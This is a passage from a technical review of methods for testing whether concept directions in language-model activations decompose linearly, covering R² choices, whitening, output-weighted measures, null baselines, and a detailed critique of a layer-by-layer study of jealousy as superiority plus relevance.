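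For the variance figures in that experiment, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) defines the variance explained by a feature as the R² of a regression that predicts the activations from the feature's value. For a feature with two equally common values, this R² is a quarter of the squared distance between the mean activations for the two values, divided by the total variance. It counts only variation associated with the feature, whereas the share of variance along a direction counts all variation along that direction, whatever its cause.

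These results matter for score fits because a score fit weights each axis by its variance. If variance is a poor guide to importance, a high R² may only show that the target and the components overlap on an axis that varies a lot. Such axes are common. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the shared axis in the 82% example would hold only 2.4% of the total variance, and the largest perpendicular direction held more than that in each of Poulis and colleagues' nine tasks. Their table doesn't show whether different concept directions share such an axis, so researchers would have to check this for the directions in their own fit.

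### Whitening

Whitening is one way to stop a few axes from dominating. It rescales the activations to have a variance of 1 along every axis. A difference in means rescales with the activations, so fitting a vector after whitening gives $M = \Sigma^{-1}$. In the running example, each direction's coordinate on the common axis shrinks from 0.3 to 0.03, and R² falls from 0.8% to about 0.0001%.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* points out that a classifier's coefficients rescale the opposite way from the activations. If the activations shrink tenfold along an axis, the coefficients on that axis must grow tenfold to keep the scores the same. For classifier directions, fitting the vectors after whitening therefore gives $M = \Sigma$, the same as fitting the scores on the original activations. If the two directions in the example were classifier coefficients, whitening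 would raise R² from 0.8% to 82%. So to identify the measure, a reader needs to know how a paper obtained its directions as well as whether it whitened the activations.

The same paper classifies common measurements by which changes of coordinates leave them unchanged. An invertible linear change does not affect whether a vector lies in a span, but it can change cosines unless it only rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales the space. So a perfect fit stays perfect under every $M$ that gives some weight to all directions, but an R² of 0.6 is specific to the $M$ used to compute it.

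*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) approximates each image's embedding by a sum of one vector per property, such as a vector for its shape and another for its colour. It uses whitening to keep dominant directions from inflating R². Suppose the embeddings have only two axes, one that varies with shape and has a variance of 99, and one that holds noise and has a variance of 1. A sum of shape and colour vectors would explain about 99% of the variance even though the embeddings contain no information about colour. After whitening, which gives both axes equal variance, the same sum would explain only about half. On real models, the whitened R² was 0.4 to 0.6, against 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The raw R² might have been higher, but models with higher whitened values also tended to recognise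 unseen combinations of properties more accurately.

Whitening can itself make directions look unrelated. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies a version of whitening to unembedding vectors, which turn a model's final activation into a score for each possible next token. This makes angles reflect the causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* cites an objection by Golechha and colleagues that whitening can itself produce near-perpendicular directions, in which case their angles would be little evidence of what the model learned. The fall from 0.8% to 0.0001% in the example is a case of this. A low R² after whitening is therefore weak evidence that two concepts are unrelated.

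### Weighting by effect on the output

Neither the identity matrix nor the covariance matrix reflects how the model uses an activation. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that two final activations should count as close if they lead to similar predictions. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become less alike.

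Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, carry this idea back to earlier layers. For a small change $\delta$ to an activation,

$$\text{KL divergence} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} G\, \delta, \qquad G = J^{\top} H J.$$

The matrix $J$ gives how much each coordinate of the final activation changes per unit change in each coordinate of the earlier layer's activation. $H$ converts a change in the final activation into a change in the predicted probabilities. It is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with each token weighted by its predicted probability.

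When $M = G$, adding the residual changes the next-token prediction $1 - R^2$ times as much as adding the target does. This holds only for small steps, and $G$ changes from text to text, so a study would have to average it over a stated set of texts. Horiba and colleagues' weighting is a version of $G$ that leaves out $J$ and takes less compute.

Wang and colleagues found that $G$ is very far from the identity matrix. In GPT-2 Small, its effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions that carry most of its weight) was between 2% and 17% of the model's 768 dimensions, depending on the layer. In the early and middle layers of two models with 8 billion parameters, it was below 0.2% of 4,096 dimensions, or about eight dimensions, though this figure was estimated within a 50-dimensional approximation. A vector fit weights all 4,096 dimensions equally, so most of its R² could come from dimensions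 that hardly affect the next token.

They also tested whether $G$ helps with steering. They steered models towards three verb forms, including the past tense, once with $G$ and once with the identity matrix in its place, and compared the side effects on unrelated tokens at the same change in the target concept. With the identity matrix, the side effects were larger by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 Small, 1.79 in Llama-3-8B and 2.45 in Qwen3-8B. At the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, the difference was not significant. Results for verb forms are weak evidence about concepts like jealousy, whose effects may appear many tokens later.

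### What plain cosine can miss

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, tested whether plain cosine picks up information that a linear classifier can read. They had three chat models play 30 hand-written personas in conversations of 15 turns, with 600 conversations per model, and tried to identify the persona from the activations. One method was a linear classifier. Another compared each activation with its ten nearest neighbours by cosine. They then repeated the neighbour method after projecting the activations onto ten directions, taken either from the classifier or from the axes of highest variance. The table gives the AUROC for each method, where 0.5 is chance:

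| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Cosine, all dimensions | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Cosine, ten classifier directions | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Cosine, ten highest-variance directions | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |

Projecting onto a subspace of ten directions before taking cosines is another choice of $M$. Keeping the classifier's directions recovered more than half of the gap in all three models, while keeping the highest-variance directions made the results slightly worse. Evidently, most of the information about personas lay outside the highest-variance directions. Standard corrections, such as subtracting the mean activation or removing the dominant directions, did not close the gap.

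The problem was smaller on single sentences with five levels of sentiment, where the classifier beat cosine by only 0.03 to 0.09 and projecting onto its directions gave no consistent gain. The study compares whole activations instead of concept directions, so it isn't a direct test of vector fits. But it shows that information can be easy to read out linearly even when cosine is low, and a low R² from a vector fit means that the cosine between the direction and its approximation is low.

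### Choosing a measure and reporting it

The right measure depends on what the researcher wants to do with the result:

| Measure | $M$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Vector fit | identity | Is the target, as a vector, close to a weighted sum of the components? |
| Score fit | covariance of the activations | On texts like these, do the component scores predict the target's score? |
| Whitened fit (differences in means) | inverse covariance | Are the directions still close when high-variance axes get no extra weight? |
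| Output-weighted fit | $G$ | Would adding a little of the sum change the next-token prediction as the target does? |
| Variance share | no fit | How much do these texts vary along this direction? |

The span claim is that the target vector lies near some weighted sum of the component vectors, so the vector fit is the natural test of it. The score fit suits monitoring, where the aim is to explain a new text's high jealousy score by its component scores, provided new texts vary in the same ways as the texts used for the fit. The output-weighted fit comes closest to testing the behaviour claim, but it only predicts the effect of a small step. An experiment that adds the weighted sum to the activations would be better evidence.

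*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* recommends that a paper state what kind of object it studies, how it obtained that object, where in the model it took the activations, and what it claims about the result. For a decomposition, this means stating whether the data points are coordinates or texts, which $M$ the fit uses, and whether the directions are differences in means or classifier coefficients. A score fit also needs a description of the texts used to compute the covariance matrix, since R² can go from 0.8% to 98% when only the texts change. Authors who report a score fit can add the vector fit with almost no extra computation, because it uses only the cosines between directions they have already computed.

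## What did the layer-by-layer study of jealousy find?

In a study from April 2026, Shou and Guan fit a regression to scores at each layer of eight language models. They conclude that the models encode jealousy as a linear combination of superiority (the other person did better) and relevance (the field matters to the person who lost out). They also steered the models along the direction for each factor, which changed how much jealousy the models predicted. The steering is fairly good evidence that the models use something along those directions. The regression is weaker evidence that jealousy is a sum of the two factors, because an additive fit can have a high R² even when one factor multiplies the effect of the other.

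### Texts, directions and regression

The eight models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B, three Qwen2.5 models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and three Gemma-3 models (4, 12 and 27 billion). Another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote 200 pairs of short scenarios for each of four concepts: jealousy, superiority, relevance and weekday. Weekday, which separates Tuesday from Thursday, is a placebo. It should be unrelated to jealousy, so a large weight for it would suggest a problem with the method.

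The two texts in a pair should differ only in the concept. Two researchers checked this by hand, and Shou and Guan dropped any pair that the model under study judged differently from the label. They computed differences in means from activations just before the model's answer, following *Representation Engineering* (2023). They tested the directions by holding out a fifth of the pairs at a time and checking whether the text with more of the concept scored higher. Accuracy was close to 100% from the middle layers onwards. In early layers it fluctuated, and directions from those layers worked poorly in later ones, which Shou and Guan attributed to surface cues such as sentence length.

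Next they purified the superiority, relevance and weekday directions against one another. They took this step from *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), which used it to steer with one feature of a situation at a time.

The regression used a second set of texts. Each combines a statement about how much the field matters, a day of the week, a failure by the main character and a result for someone else. In one text, "you" are a benchwarmer on a college baseball team who has dreamed for four years of becoming the ace pitcher, and a teammate gets the position. In another, you joined the team for course credits, and the teammate doesn't make the cut either. At each middle and late layer, Shou and Guan projected the activations onto the jealousy direction and the three purified directions, rescaled every set of scores to a mean of 0 and a standard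 deviation of 1, and fitted

$$s_{\text{jealousy}} \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 s_{\text{superiority}} + \beta_2 s_{\text{relevance}} + \beta_3 s_{\text{weekday}}.$$

Superiority and relevance had clearly positive weights, while weekday's weight stayed near zero. In the earliest layers, superiority had the larger weight in the Qwen models, and relevance had the larger weight in the Llama and Gemma models. Relevance's weight rose relative to superiority's with depth in all eight models, and by the final layers it was larger or nearly as large. Shou and Guan plot R² for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-14B, where it peaks in later layers. They describe the fit as high in all eight models but give no values in the text.

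### What a high R² could mean here

All the scores are projections of the same activations, so R² can be high just because the texts vary a lot along one axis that the jealousy direction shares with the components. Purifying the components does not prevent this, since it leaves R² unchanged.

A high R² in late layers also doesn't mean that the directions are close there. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* compared emotion directions with directions for two features of a situation, its pleasantness and whether someone else was responsible for it. In Llama-3.2-1B, which Shou and Guan also used, the cosines made psychological sense in all layers but faded to near zero by the last one. The two results don't contradict each other, because those directions came from trained linear models instead of differences in means, and the emotion was not jealousy.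 But if jealousy behaved the same way, a vector fit would get worse in the same layers where Shou and Guan's score fit is best. Shou and Guan could check this by computing the cosines between their own directions.

Shou and Guan also checked the jealousy scores against labels from 1 (no jealousy) to 5 (malicious envy) and found strong correlations in late layers of all eight models. These labels are not independent ratings of each text. They follow from a rule that maps the two ingredients to a number:

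| Other person superior? | Field matters? | Jealousy label | Best additive prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 5 | 4.25 | +0.75 |
| yes | no | 2 | 2.75 | −0.75 |
| no | yes | 1 | 1.75 | −0.75 |
| no | no | 1 | 0.25 | +0.75 |

With equal numbers of texts in each row, a direction that perfectly detected superiority and nothing else would correlate at 0.76 with these labels. A strong correlation is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents jealousy rather than one of its ingredients.

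### A sum or a multiplier?

Shou and Guan describe superiority as a trigger for jealousy and relevance as a "multiplier or amplifier", comparing them to a switch and a variable resistor in an electrical circuit. This differs from a weighted sum, in which relevance adds the same amount of jealousy whether or not the other person did better. If relevance is a multiplier, it adds jealousy only when the other person did better. Statisticians call this dependence an interaction.

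The labelling rule contains an interaction. Relevance raises the label by 3 points when the other person is superior (from 2 to 5) and by 0 when they are not. The fourth column of the table gives the best that an additive model can do. It starts from the average label, 2.25, then adds or subtracts 1.25 for superiority and 0.75 for relevance. Every prediction is off by 0.75, so the squared errors add up to 4 × 0.5625 = 2.25. The squared distances of the labels from their average add up to 10.75. The additive model therefore has

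$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{2.25}{10.75} \approx 0.79.$$

So a model with no interaction term explains 79% of the variance in a rule intended to represent an interaction. Even if jealousy were present only when both ingredients were, with a label of 5 for that case and 1 for the other three, the additive model would explain 67%.

67% is the minimum for any rule in which neither ingredient ever lowers jealousy. Let $d_1$ be the effect of superiority when the field matters and $d_0$ its effect when the field doesn't. If superiority and relevance are coded as +1 for yes and −1 for no, the weight of superiority is $(d_1 + d_0)/4$ and the weight of the interaction is $(d_1 - d_0)/4$. Since neither effect is negative, the interaction's weight can't be larger in size than superiority's or, by the same argument, relevance's. With equal numbers of texts in each combination, the variance is the sum of the three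 squared weights, so the interaction accounts for at most a third of it.

These percentages come from treating each ingredient as a yes-or-no label. Real scores also vary among texts with the same labels, which can lower R², or raise it because all the scores come from the same activations. So an R² of 90% would not rule out an interaction either.

The growing weight of relevance doesn't show that it multiplies anything, because a purely additive rule could produce the same pattern. For example, a rule that adds one point to jealousy for superiority and two for relevance would give relevance the larger weight. If the jealousy scores followed Shou and Guan's labelling rule and the component scores followed their labels, the standardised weights would be 0.76 for superiority and 0.46 for relevance. Late layers in most of the models seem to have the opposite order, or close to it, so the interaction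 in the rule doesn't explain relevance's large weight there.

The human evidence is better on this point, though some of it has the same gap. *When Your Gain Is My Pain and Your Pain Is My Gain* (2009), a brain-imaging study, found that people felt more envy when the other person was superior in a field that mattered to them. Shou and Guan quote three average ratings from it: 1.0 with no superior person, 2.1 for a superior person in an irrelevant field, and 4.0 for a superior person in a relevant one. The rating for a non-superior person in a relevant field is missing, and it is needed to tell a sum from a multiplier. That rating would be 2.9 under a sum and 1.0 under a pure multiplier. Even if it were 1.0, an additive model would explain 85% of the variance across the four ratings. Shou and Guan also cite a 1984 experiment by Salovey and Rodin in which envy stayed near zero without a superior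 rival, however relevant the field, which supports an interaction in people.

### Testing for the interaction

The missing test is a regression with an interaction term. The second set of texts is well suited to it, because its template covers all the combinations of ingredients and each text has a label for each one. With $S$ and $R$ equal to +1 or −1 for superiority and relevance, the regression at each layer would be

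$$s_{\text{jealousy}} \approx b_0 + b_1 S + b_2 R + b_3\, S R.$$

If superiority and relevance have separate effects that add up to the jealousy score, $b_3$ should be close to zero. If relevance amplifies the effect of superiority, $b_3$ should be positive, and it would be as large as $b_2$ if relevance had no effect on its own.

It is tempting to keep the original regression and just add the product of the two component scores. This can miss an interaction, because the component scores may already contain it. Suppose, in an invented example, that activations have three coordinates holding $S$, $R$ and $SR$. The direction (1.25, 0.75, 0.75) then gives exactly the jealousy labels, minus their average. Suppose also that 80% of the superiority pairs are about fields that matter to the narrator. The difference in means for superiority then picks up some of the third coordinate and points along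 (1, 0, 0.6). If the relevance pairs have a superior rival half the time, their direction is (0, 1, 0). Now

$$1.25 \times (1, 0, 0.6) + 0.75 \times (0, 1, 0) = (1.25, 0.75, 0.75).$$

In this example, jealousy is a linear combination of the other directions, but it still depends on an interaction between its ingredients, with relevance as a multiplier. The vector fit and the score fit both have an R² of 100%, so a product term could not improve either fit. The superiority direction would also pass Shou and Guan's accuracy check, since it gives the superior version of every pair a higher score. Only the regression on labels would reveal the multiplier.

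A language model can represent an interaction because its layers are nonlinear. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) trained small networks on an artificial language in which some effects were additive and one was an interaction. A linear network could not encode the interaction at any width, because a linear map of additive inputs is still additive. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer encoded it, and wider ones encoded more of it.

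Researchers have already run tests of this kind on other questions. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested whether a language model's chance of giving a correct answer depends separately on the fact and on the task used to ask for it. If so, the log-probability of the answer should be the sum of a fact term and a task term. The paper rejected this additive form at every training checkpoint tested. On raw probabilities, the interaction between fact and task accounted for 41% of the variance in the final model.

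Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, split whole activations in this way and then tested whether the model used the parts. Their prompts gave an event's starting and ending months, A and B, and asked for the month that comes the same length of time after a third month, C. For two ingredients such as superiority and relevance, their method would write the average activation for each combination as

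$$h(S, R) = \mu + h_S + h_R + h_{SR}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $h_S$ is the average for texts with that value of $S$, minus $\mu$, $h_R$ is the same for relevance, and $h_{SR}$ is the remainder. The split is exact, so there is no R² to interpret.

In Llama-3.1-8B, another of the models in the jealousy study, subtracting the interaction between A and B sharply reduced accuracy at layers 15 to 17, and subtracting the three-way interaction did so from about layer 18. Subtracting the interaction between B and C, or between C and A, had little effect, although both had a clear structure in the activations. An interaction can therefore be present without affecting the answer. In late layers, keeping only the average activation and the three-way interaction gave better answers than the unmodified model. Calendar arithmetic was likely to need interactions because it can't be done by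 adding up separate effects of the months. Jealousy may not need them, but the same experiment would work for it. If the model uses $h_{SR}$, removing it should shift the model's jealousy ratings towards the additive predictions in the table.

*Representation Engineering* had earlier tried a formula that multiplies its components, and Shou and Guan cite that experiment as an inspiration for their texts. It defined risk as expected loss, the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by how bad it is. A language model wrote five likely consequences for each scenario, and the formula combined scores along a probability direction and a utility direction. The logarithm of the result correlated with the scores along a separate risk direction, most clearly in earlier layers. This tests the kind of combination that a multiplier claim describes, but a positive correlation alone can't show that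 multiplying works better than adding.

### What the weekday placebo rules out

Weekday's near-zero weight shows that the regression doesn't give a large weight to every direction extracted this way. The weekday direction came from the same extraction method and the same number of pairs as the others, and the day also varies across the regression texts.

Shou and Guan go further and write that a near-zero weight "effectively rules out statistical artifacts". Placebos of this kind come from epidemiology, where researchers call them negative controls. Bots, Schultze and colleagues give two requirements for them in *Negative controls and how to use them* (2026). The control must have no causal link to the outcome, and it must be open to the same biases as the variable of interest. Weekday meets the first requirement well, because Tuesday and Thursday are both ordinary working days and the choice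 between them should hardly affect anyone's mood. For the same reason, weekday probably fails the second requirement.

One likely source of bias is general emotional tone. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* describes earlier work on 171 emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the main axes were valence (pleasant or unpleasant) and arousal (calm or agitated). Jealousy, losing to a rival and failing at something important could all share these axes, while Tuesday and Thursday would not. Suppose that the jealousy, superiority and relevance directions each have a coordinate of 0.6 on a shared axis of unpleasantness and are otherwise perpendicular, and that weekday is perpendicular to all of them. If the activations have a variance of 10 along the shared axis and 1 elsewhere, the score fit has an R² of 78%. Both ingredients get positive weights and weekday gets zero, the pattern Shou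 and Guan report, even though jealousy shares only unpleasantness with its supposed ingredients in this example.

The answer words could cause a similar problem. The superiority prompt asks whether the other person's advantage is "High" or "Low", so a direction taken just before the answer may partly represent being about to answer "High". *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a related confound, in which a difference-in-means steering direction captures a preference for one answer label over the other. If the jealousy and relevance prompts use the same two words and the weekday prompt doesn't, the placebo can't detect this overlap. Reversing the question in half the prompts, so that more superiority calls for the answer "Low", would largely cancel the effect of the answer words.

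A better placebo would use the same answer words as the other prompts and ask about something unpleasant that isn't an ingredient of jealousy, such as whether the narrator got soaked in the rain on the way home. If its weight were also near zero, emotional tone would be a much less likely explanation. Even then, as Bots and colleagues point out, a null result can come from imprecise estimates or from two biases that cancel out. They recommend deciding in advance what will count as null. Shou and Guan sensibly look mainly at the size of weekday's weight instead of its statistical significance, but they set no threshold for "near-zero".

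### What the steering shows

For the steering experiments, Shou and Guan separated texts with low jealousy labels from those with the highest label, and kept only those whose labels roughly matched the model's ratings. They added a purified direction to the activations for the low-jealousy texts and subtracted it for the high-jealousy ones. Steering at early layers had erratic effects. In the middle and late layers of most models, adding the superiority or relevance direction raised the predicted jealousy, and subtracting either one lowered it. Adding or subtracting the same amount of the weekday direction had little effect.

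This test goes beyond the regression because it measures how changing the activations affects the output. It also makes it unlikely that just any push of that size would have moved the ratings. In Gemma-3-12B, they looked most closely at layer 23, where steering with the ingredients worked best. That choice favours the ingredients over weekday, but their scan of all the layers shows a similar pattern. When they removed each ingredient from the same model's activations by projecting out its direction, predicted jealousy fell. They did not rely on this removal test for the other models because later layers can compensate for a missing component.

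A single placebo direction gives only one comparison, while many random vectors would show how much ratings move by chance. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) made this kind of comparison when steering a Gemma model towards using analogies. Random vectors of the same length left its main quality score at about 3.22, while the analogy direction raised it to 3.94. However, random vectors would be no better than the weekday direction at detecting a shared emotional tone. The answer-word problem also remains, because a direction that partly means "High" might raise any rating on a scale from 1 to 5. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) checks for this by testing a fixed steering direction and strength with different ways of encoding the answer. For jealousy, a simple version would reverse the scale so that 1 means the most jealous.

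The steering results could also help to decide between a sum and a multiplier. If adding a direction works like switching that ingredient on, the labelling rule predicts very different changes for the three kinds of low-jealousy text:

| Text before steering | Label | With superiority added | With relevance added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior person, irrelevant field | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| No superior person, relevant field | 1 | 5 | 1 |
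| Neither | 1 | 2 | 1 |

An additive model predicts that adding a missing ingredient always has the same effect, 2.5 points for superiority and 1.5 for relevance. Shou and Guan report the average shift over the low-jealousy texts, which hides whether the effect varies between texts. They found that relevance was slightly better at raising jealousy and superiority slightly better at lowering it, and they read this as support for the trigger-and-amplifier account. The labelling rule also predicts that superiority is better at lowering jealousy, since removing it takes the label from 5 to 1, while removing relevance takes it only to 2. But with equal numbers of the three kinds of low-jealousy text, the rule predicts that superiority is better at raising jealousy too (1.67 points on average, against 1 for relevance). Under the rule, relevance would raise jealousy more only if the low-jealousy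 set contained many texts with a superior person in an irrelevant field. Breaking the results down by kind of text would show whether the effect of adding relevance depends on superiority, without new steering runs.

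## How good a fit would arise without any compositional relation?

An R² means little without a null baseline, which is the R² that would arise if the target had no compositional relation to the components. This baseline is close to zero for random directions, but for real concept directions it can be 40% or even 100%, depending on how researchers compute the directions.

### Random directions

Suppose the target is a random direction in a space of $d$ dimensions, and $k$ components span a $k$-dimensional part of that space. Rotate the axes so that the first $k$ of them lie in the span. If the target has length 1, its squared coordinates add up to 1, and each averages $1/d$ because no axis is special. R² is the sum of the first $k$ squared coordinates, so

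$$\text{average } R^2 = \frac{k}{d}.$$

In 4,096 dimensions, three components explain on average 0.07% of a random target's squared length, and they explain more than 0.19% for only one random target in twenty. Explaining half takes 2,048 components on average, and 4,096 linearly independent components fit any target exactly.

This baseline is the wrong comparison because concept directions are far from random. Almost any fit to three plausible component directions looks impressive against it, since even an R² of 1% would be more than ten times the baseline average.

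### Concept directions crowd together

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) extracted directions for 385 personality scales, such as joyful–miserable, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each direction is the difference between the model's mean activations when playing fictional characters from one end of the scale and from the other. The activations have 3,584 coordinates, but one axis accounts for 37% of the variance among the 385 directions and a second for another 22%. Geng and colleagues interpret these axes as intellectual competence and social warmth.

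The participation ratio summarises this kind of crowding in one number. If the directions have variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ along their principal axes, it is

$$\frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots}.$$

This equals 1 when all the variance lies along one axis, and 10 when ten axes share it equally. For the 385 trait directions it is 5.16.

The participation ratio also gives a baseline for R². When the directions have equal lengths and average out to roughly zero, its reciprocal is the average squared cosine over all pairs, including each direction paired with itself. Excluding those self-pairs gives about 0.19 here. So if the trait directions have similar lengths, one of them explains about 19% of another on average, almost 700 times the chance value of 1/3,584. The average cosine is still only 0.003, because the order of the two ends of each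 scale is arbitrary and positive and negative cosines cancel.

On average, three randomly chosen trait directions would explain more than 19% but less than 69% of a fourth trait direction. The upper bound holds because even the best three axes account for less than 69% of the variance. Using $k/5$ as the baseline would be too crude, since it takes 21 axes to reach 90% of the variance.

Emotion directions also vary mostly along a few dimensions. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) reports participation ratios between 6.9 and 8.4 for 171 emotions in six Gemma 2 models. The main axis was valence, as in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some pairs are much closer than average. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.987 between "afraid" and "scared", so either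 direction explains 97% of the other's squared length. This very good fit shows only that the two words are near-synonyms.

Near-synonyms are easy to screen out. Geng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.765 between the similarities among their trait directions and those in human ratings. When they excluded pairs of traits that people treat as almost interchangeable, the correlation fell only to 0.708. The same filter would work on a list of candidate components.

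In a score fit, even random directions can exceed $k/d$, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. In Poulis and colleagues' task of counting over five cities, one direction accounted for 42.63% of the variance. If the remaining variance were spread evenly, the scores along two random directions would have an average squared correlation of about 9%. If it were spread unevenly, this figure would tend to be higher.

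### A null that keeps the overlap

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, calculated a null that allows for overlap between directions. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics too. Nghiem and colleagues wanted to detect this emergent misalignment from activations during training. Before training, they extracted directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, from four models, then measured how far training moved the average activation along each direction.

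This gave seven numbers for each of 48 training runs, and a single axis accounted for 78.6% of their variance. If the seven numbers varied independently and by equal amounts, one axis would account for about 14%. But the trait directions overlap, with average absolute cosines between 0.24 and 0.42 depending on the model, so movement along one tends to be measured as movement along the others too.

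To see how much this matters, Nghiem and colleagues replaced every change in activation with a random one of the same length, projected it onto the same seven traits, and recomputed the main axis. They did this 1,000 times. In 95% of the repetitions, the main axis held at most 54.5% of the variance. The observed share is 24 points above this demanding threshold, which is still a clear result but far less striking than the comparison of 79% with 14%. The threshold also depends on the model. For Gemma alone it was 78.0%, so a share of 78% would have been unremarkable there, but the observed share was 99.6%.

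They also removed the overlap between traits by whitening, which lowered the main axis's share to 56.9%. This figure can't be compared with the 54.5%, because the null still contains the overlap. The null also draws its changes evenly from all directions, so it doesn't account for any clustering among the changes that training produces.

### Subtracting the same reference

Researchers often compute concept directions by subtracting the same neutral average from each concept's average. This alone can make unrelated concepts look related.

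Suppose the average activation for concept $i$ is $m + e_i$ and the neutral average is $m + e_0$, where $m$ is the part that all the texts share. The direction for concept $i$ is then $e_i - e_0$. Suppose also that the concepts are unrelated, and that all the $e$'s, including $e_0$, are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. Each direction then has a squared length of 2, and any two directions have a dot product of 1, which comes entirely from $e_0$, so their cosine is 1/2.

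Every cosine in the normal equations is therefore 1/2, and by symmetry all $k$ weights are equal. Each equation becomes

$$w + \frac{k-1}{2}\,w = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

and the explained variance is

$$R^2 = k \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{k+1} = \frac{k}{2(k+1)}.$$

One unrelated component explains 25% of the target, three explain 37.5% and five explain 42%. The share approaches 50% as more are added, because averaging many components cancels what is specific to each and leaves $-e_0$, which makes up half of the target's squared length.

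The shared part can be larger than this. Emotional stories may all differ from neutral ones in the same ways, perhaps by having more dialogue, and this adds the same vector to every direction. If every pair of directions has the same cosine $\rho$, the formula becomes

$$R^2 = \frac{k\rho^2}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.75$, five components explain 70% of the target.

Pan and colleagues' steering directions for four values, all computed with neutral prompts as the reference, overlap this much. In one Llama model, their condition numbers are 11.3 to 16.4. If every pair of directions had the same cosine, it would be 0.72 to 0.79, and the other three directions would explain 64% to 73% of each one. The shared neutral baseline could cause this overlap, but so could real similarity between the values.

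Giving each concept its own comparison texts avoids the problem. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1,036 concepts, pairing each with an opposite, such as honesty with deception. For each pair, a language model wrote a shared setup and then a story for each side, and the direction is the difference between the two sides' mean activations. The directions for two unrelated pairs then have no common term. But the choice of opposite becomes part of what the direction means, since contrasting honesty with tact would give a different direction from contrasting it with deception.

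### Subtracting the average of the set

Studies of emotion often subtract the average over all the emotions instead of a neutral baseline. Hollowell's replication paper describes the full procedure, which other researchers had first used on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. Hollowell ran them through Gemma 2 27B and averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be established. Hollowell then averaged over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all 171 emotions. Finally, Hollowell removed the directions that account for half of the variance in emotionally neutral dialogues, which took out 18% of the emotion vectors' variance.

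Subtracting the overall average makes the vectors add up to zero. It follows that

$$v_1 = -(v_2 + v_3 + \dots + v_{171}).$$

The 171 emotion vectors sum to zero, so each one is exactly a weighted sum of the other 170, with every weight equal to −1 and an R² of 100%. The same would hold for 171 random vectors that sum to zero, even though the chance baseline for 170 components in this model's 4,608 dimensions is only 3.7%. The cleanup doesn't change this, because the vectors still sum to zero after the same directions are removed from each.

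Hollowell doesn't try to decompose its emotion vectors, so this doesn't affect the published results. It would affect anyone who fits one such vector as a linear combination of all the others.

With fewer components, the size of the problem depends on the size of the set. Suppose there are $n$ emotions whose averages were perpendicular and equally long before the subtraction. Afterwards, every pair has a cosine of $-1/(n-1)$, and $k$ of the emotions explain

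$$R^2 = \frac{k}{(n-1)(n-k)}$$

of another. Five out of 171 explain only 0.02%. For the 48 emotions in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), which include jealousy, five explain 0.25%. But *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) subtracts the average over just six basic emotions, where the effect would be large:

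| Components used, out of the other five | R² for unrelated emotions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 5 | 100% |

Roughly equal negative weights are a warning sign. In this example, requiring non-negative weights would bring R² down to zero.

A better reference is the average over emotions that are neither the target nor components of the fit. With 160 such emotions and the same assumptions, five unrelated components would explain about 0.02%. The cleaning in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* uses only neutral stories, so there is no reason to expect its vectors to add up to zero.

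### Building a component from the target

A fit can also look good because the target was used to construct one of the components. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether models refuse in the same way when they don't know an answer and when a request is unsafe. They wrote sets of four closely matched prompts. In one set, the user asks for the phone number of a character in a novel (impossible to answer), a named person in the user's building (private), the Library of Congress (easy to answer) and the building's management office (harmless). They kept the 213 sets in which all six of their models refused the first two prompts and answered the other two.

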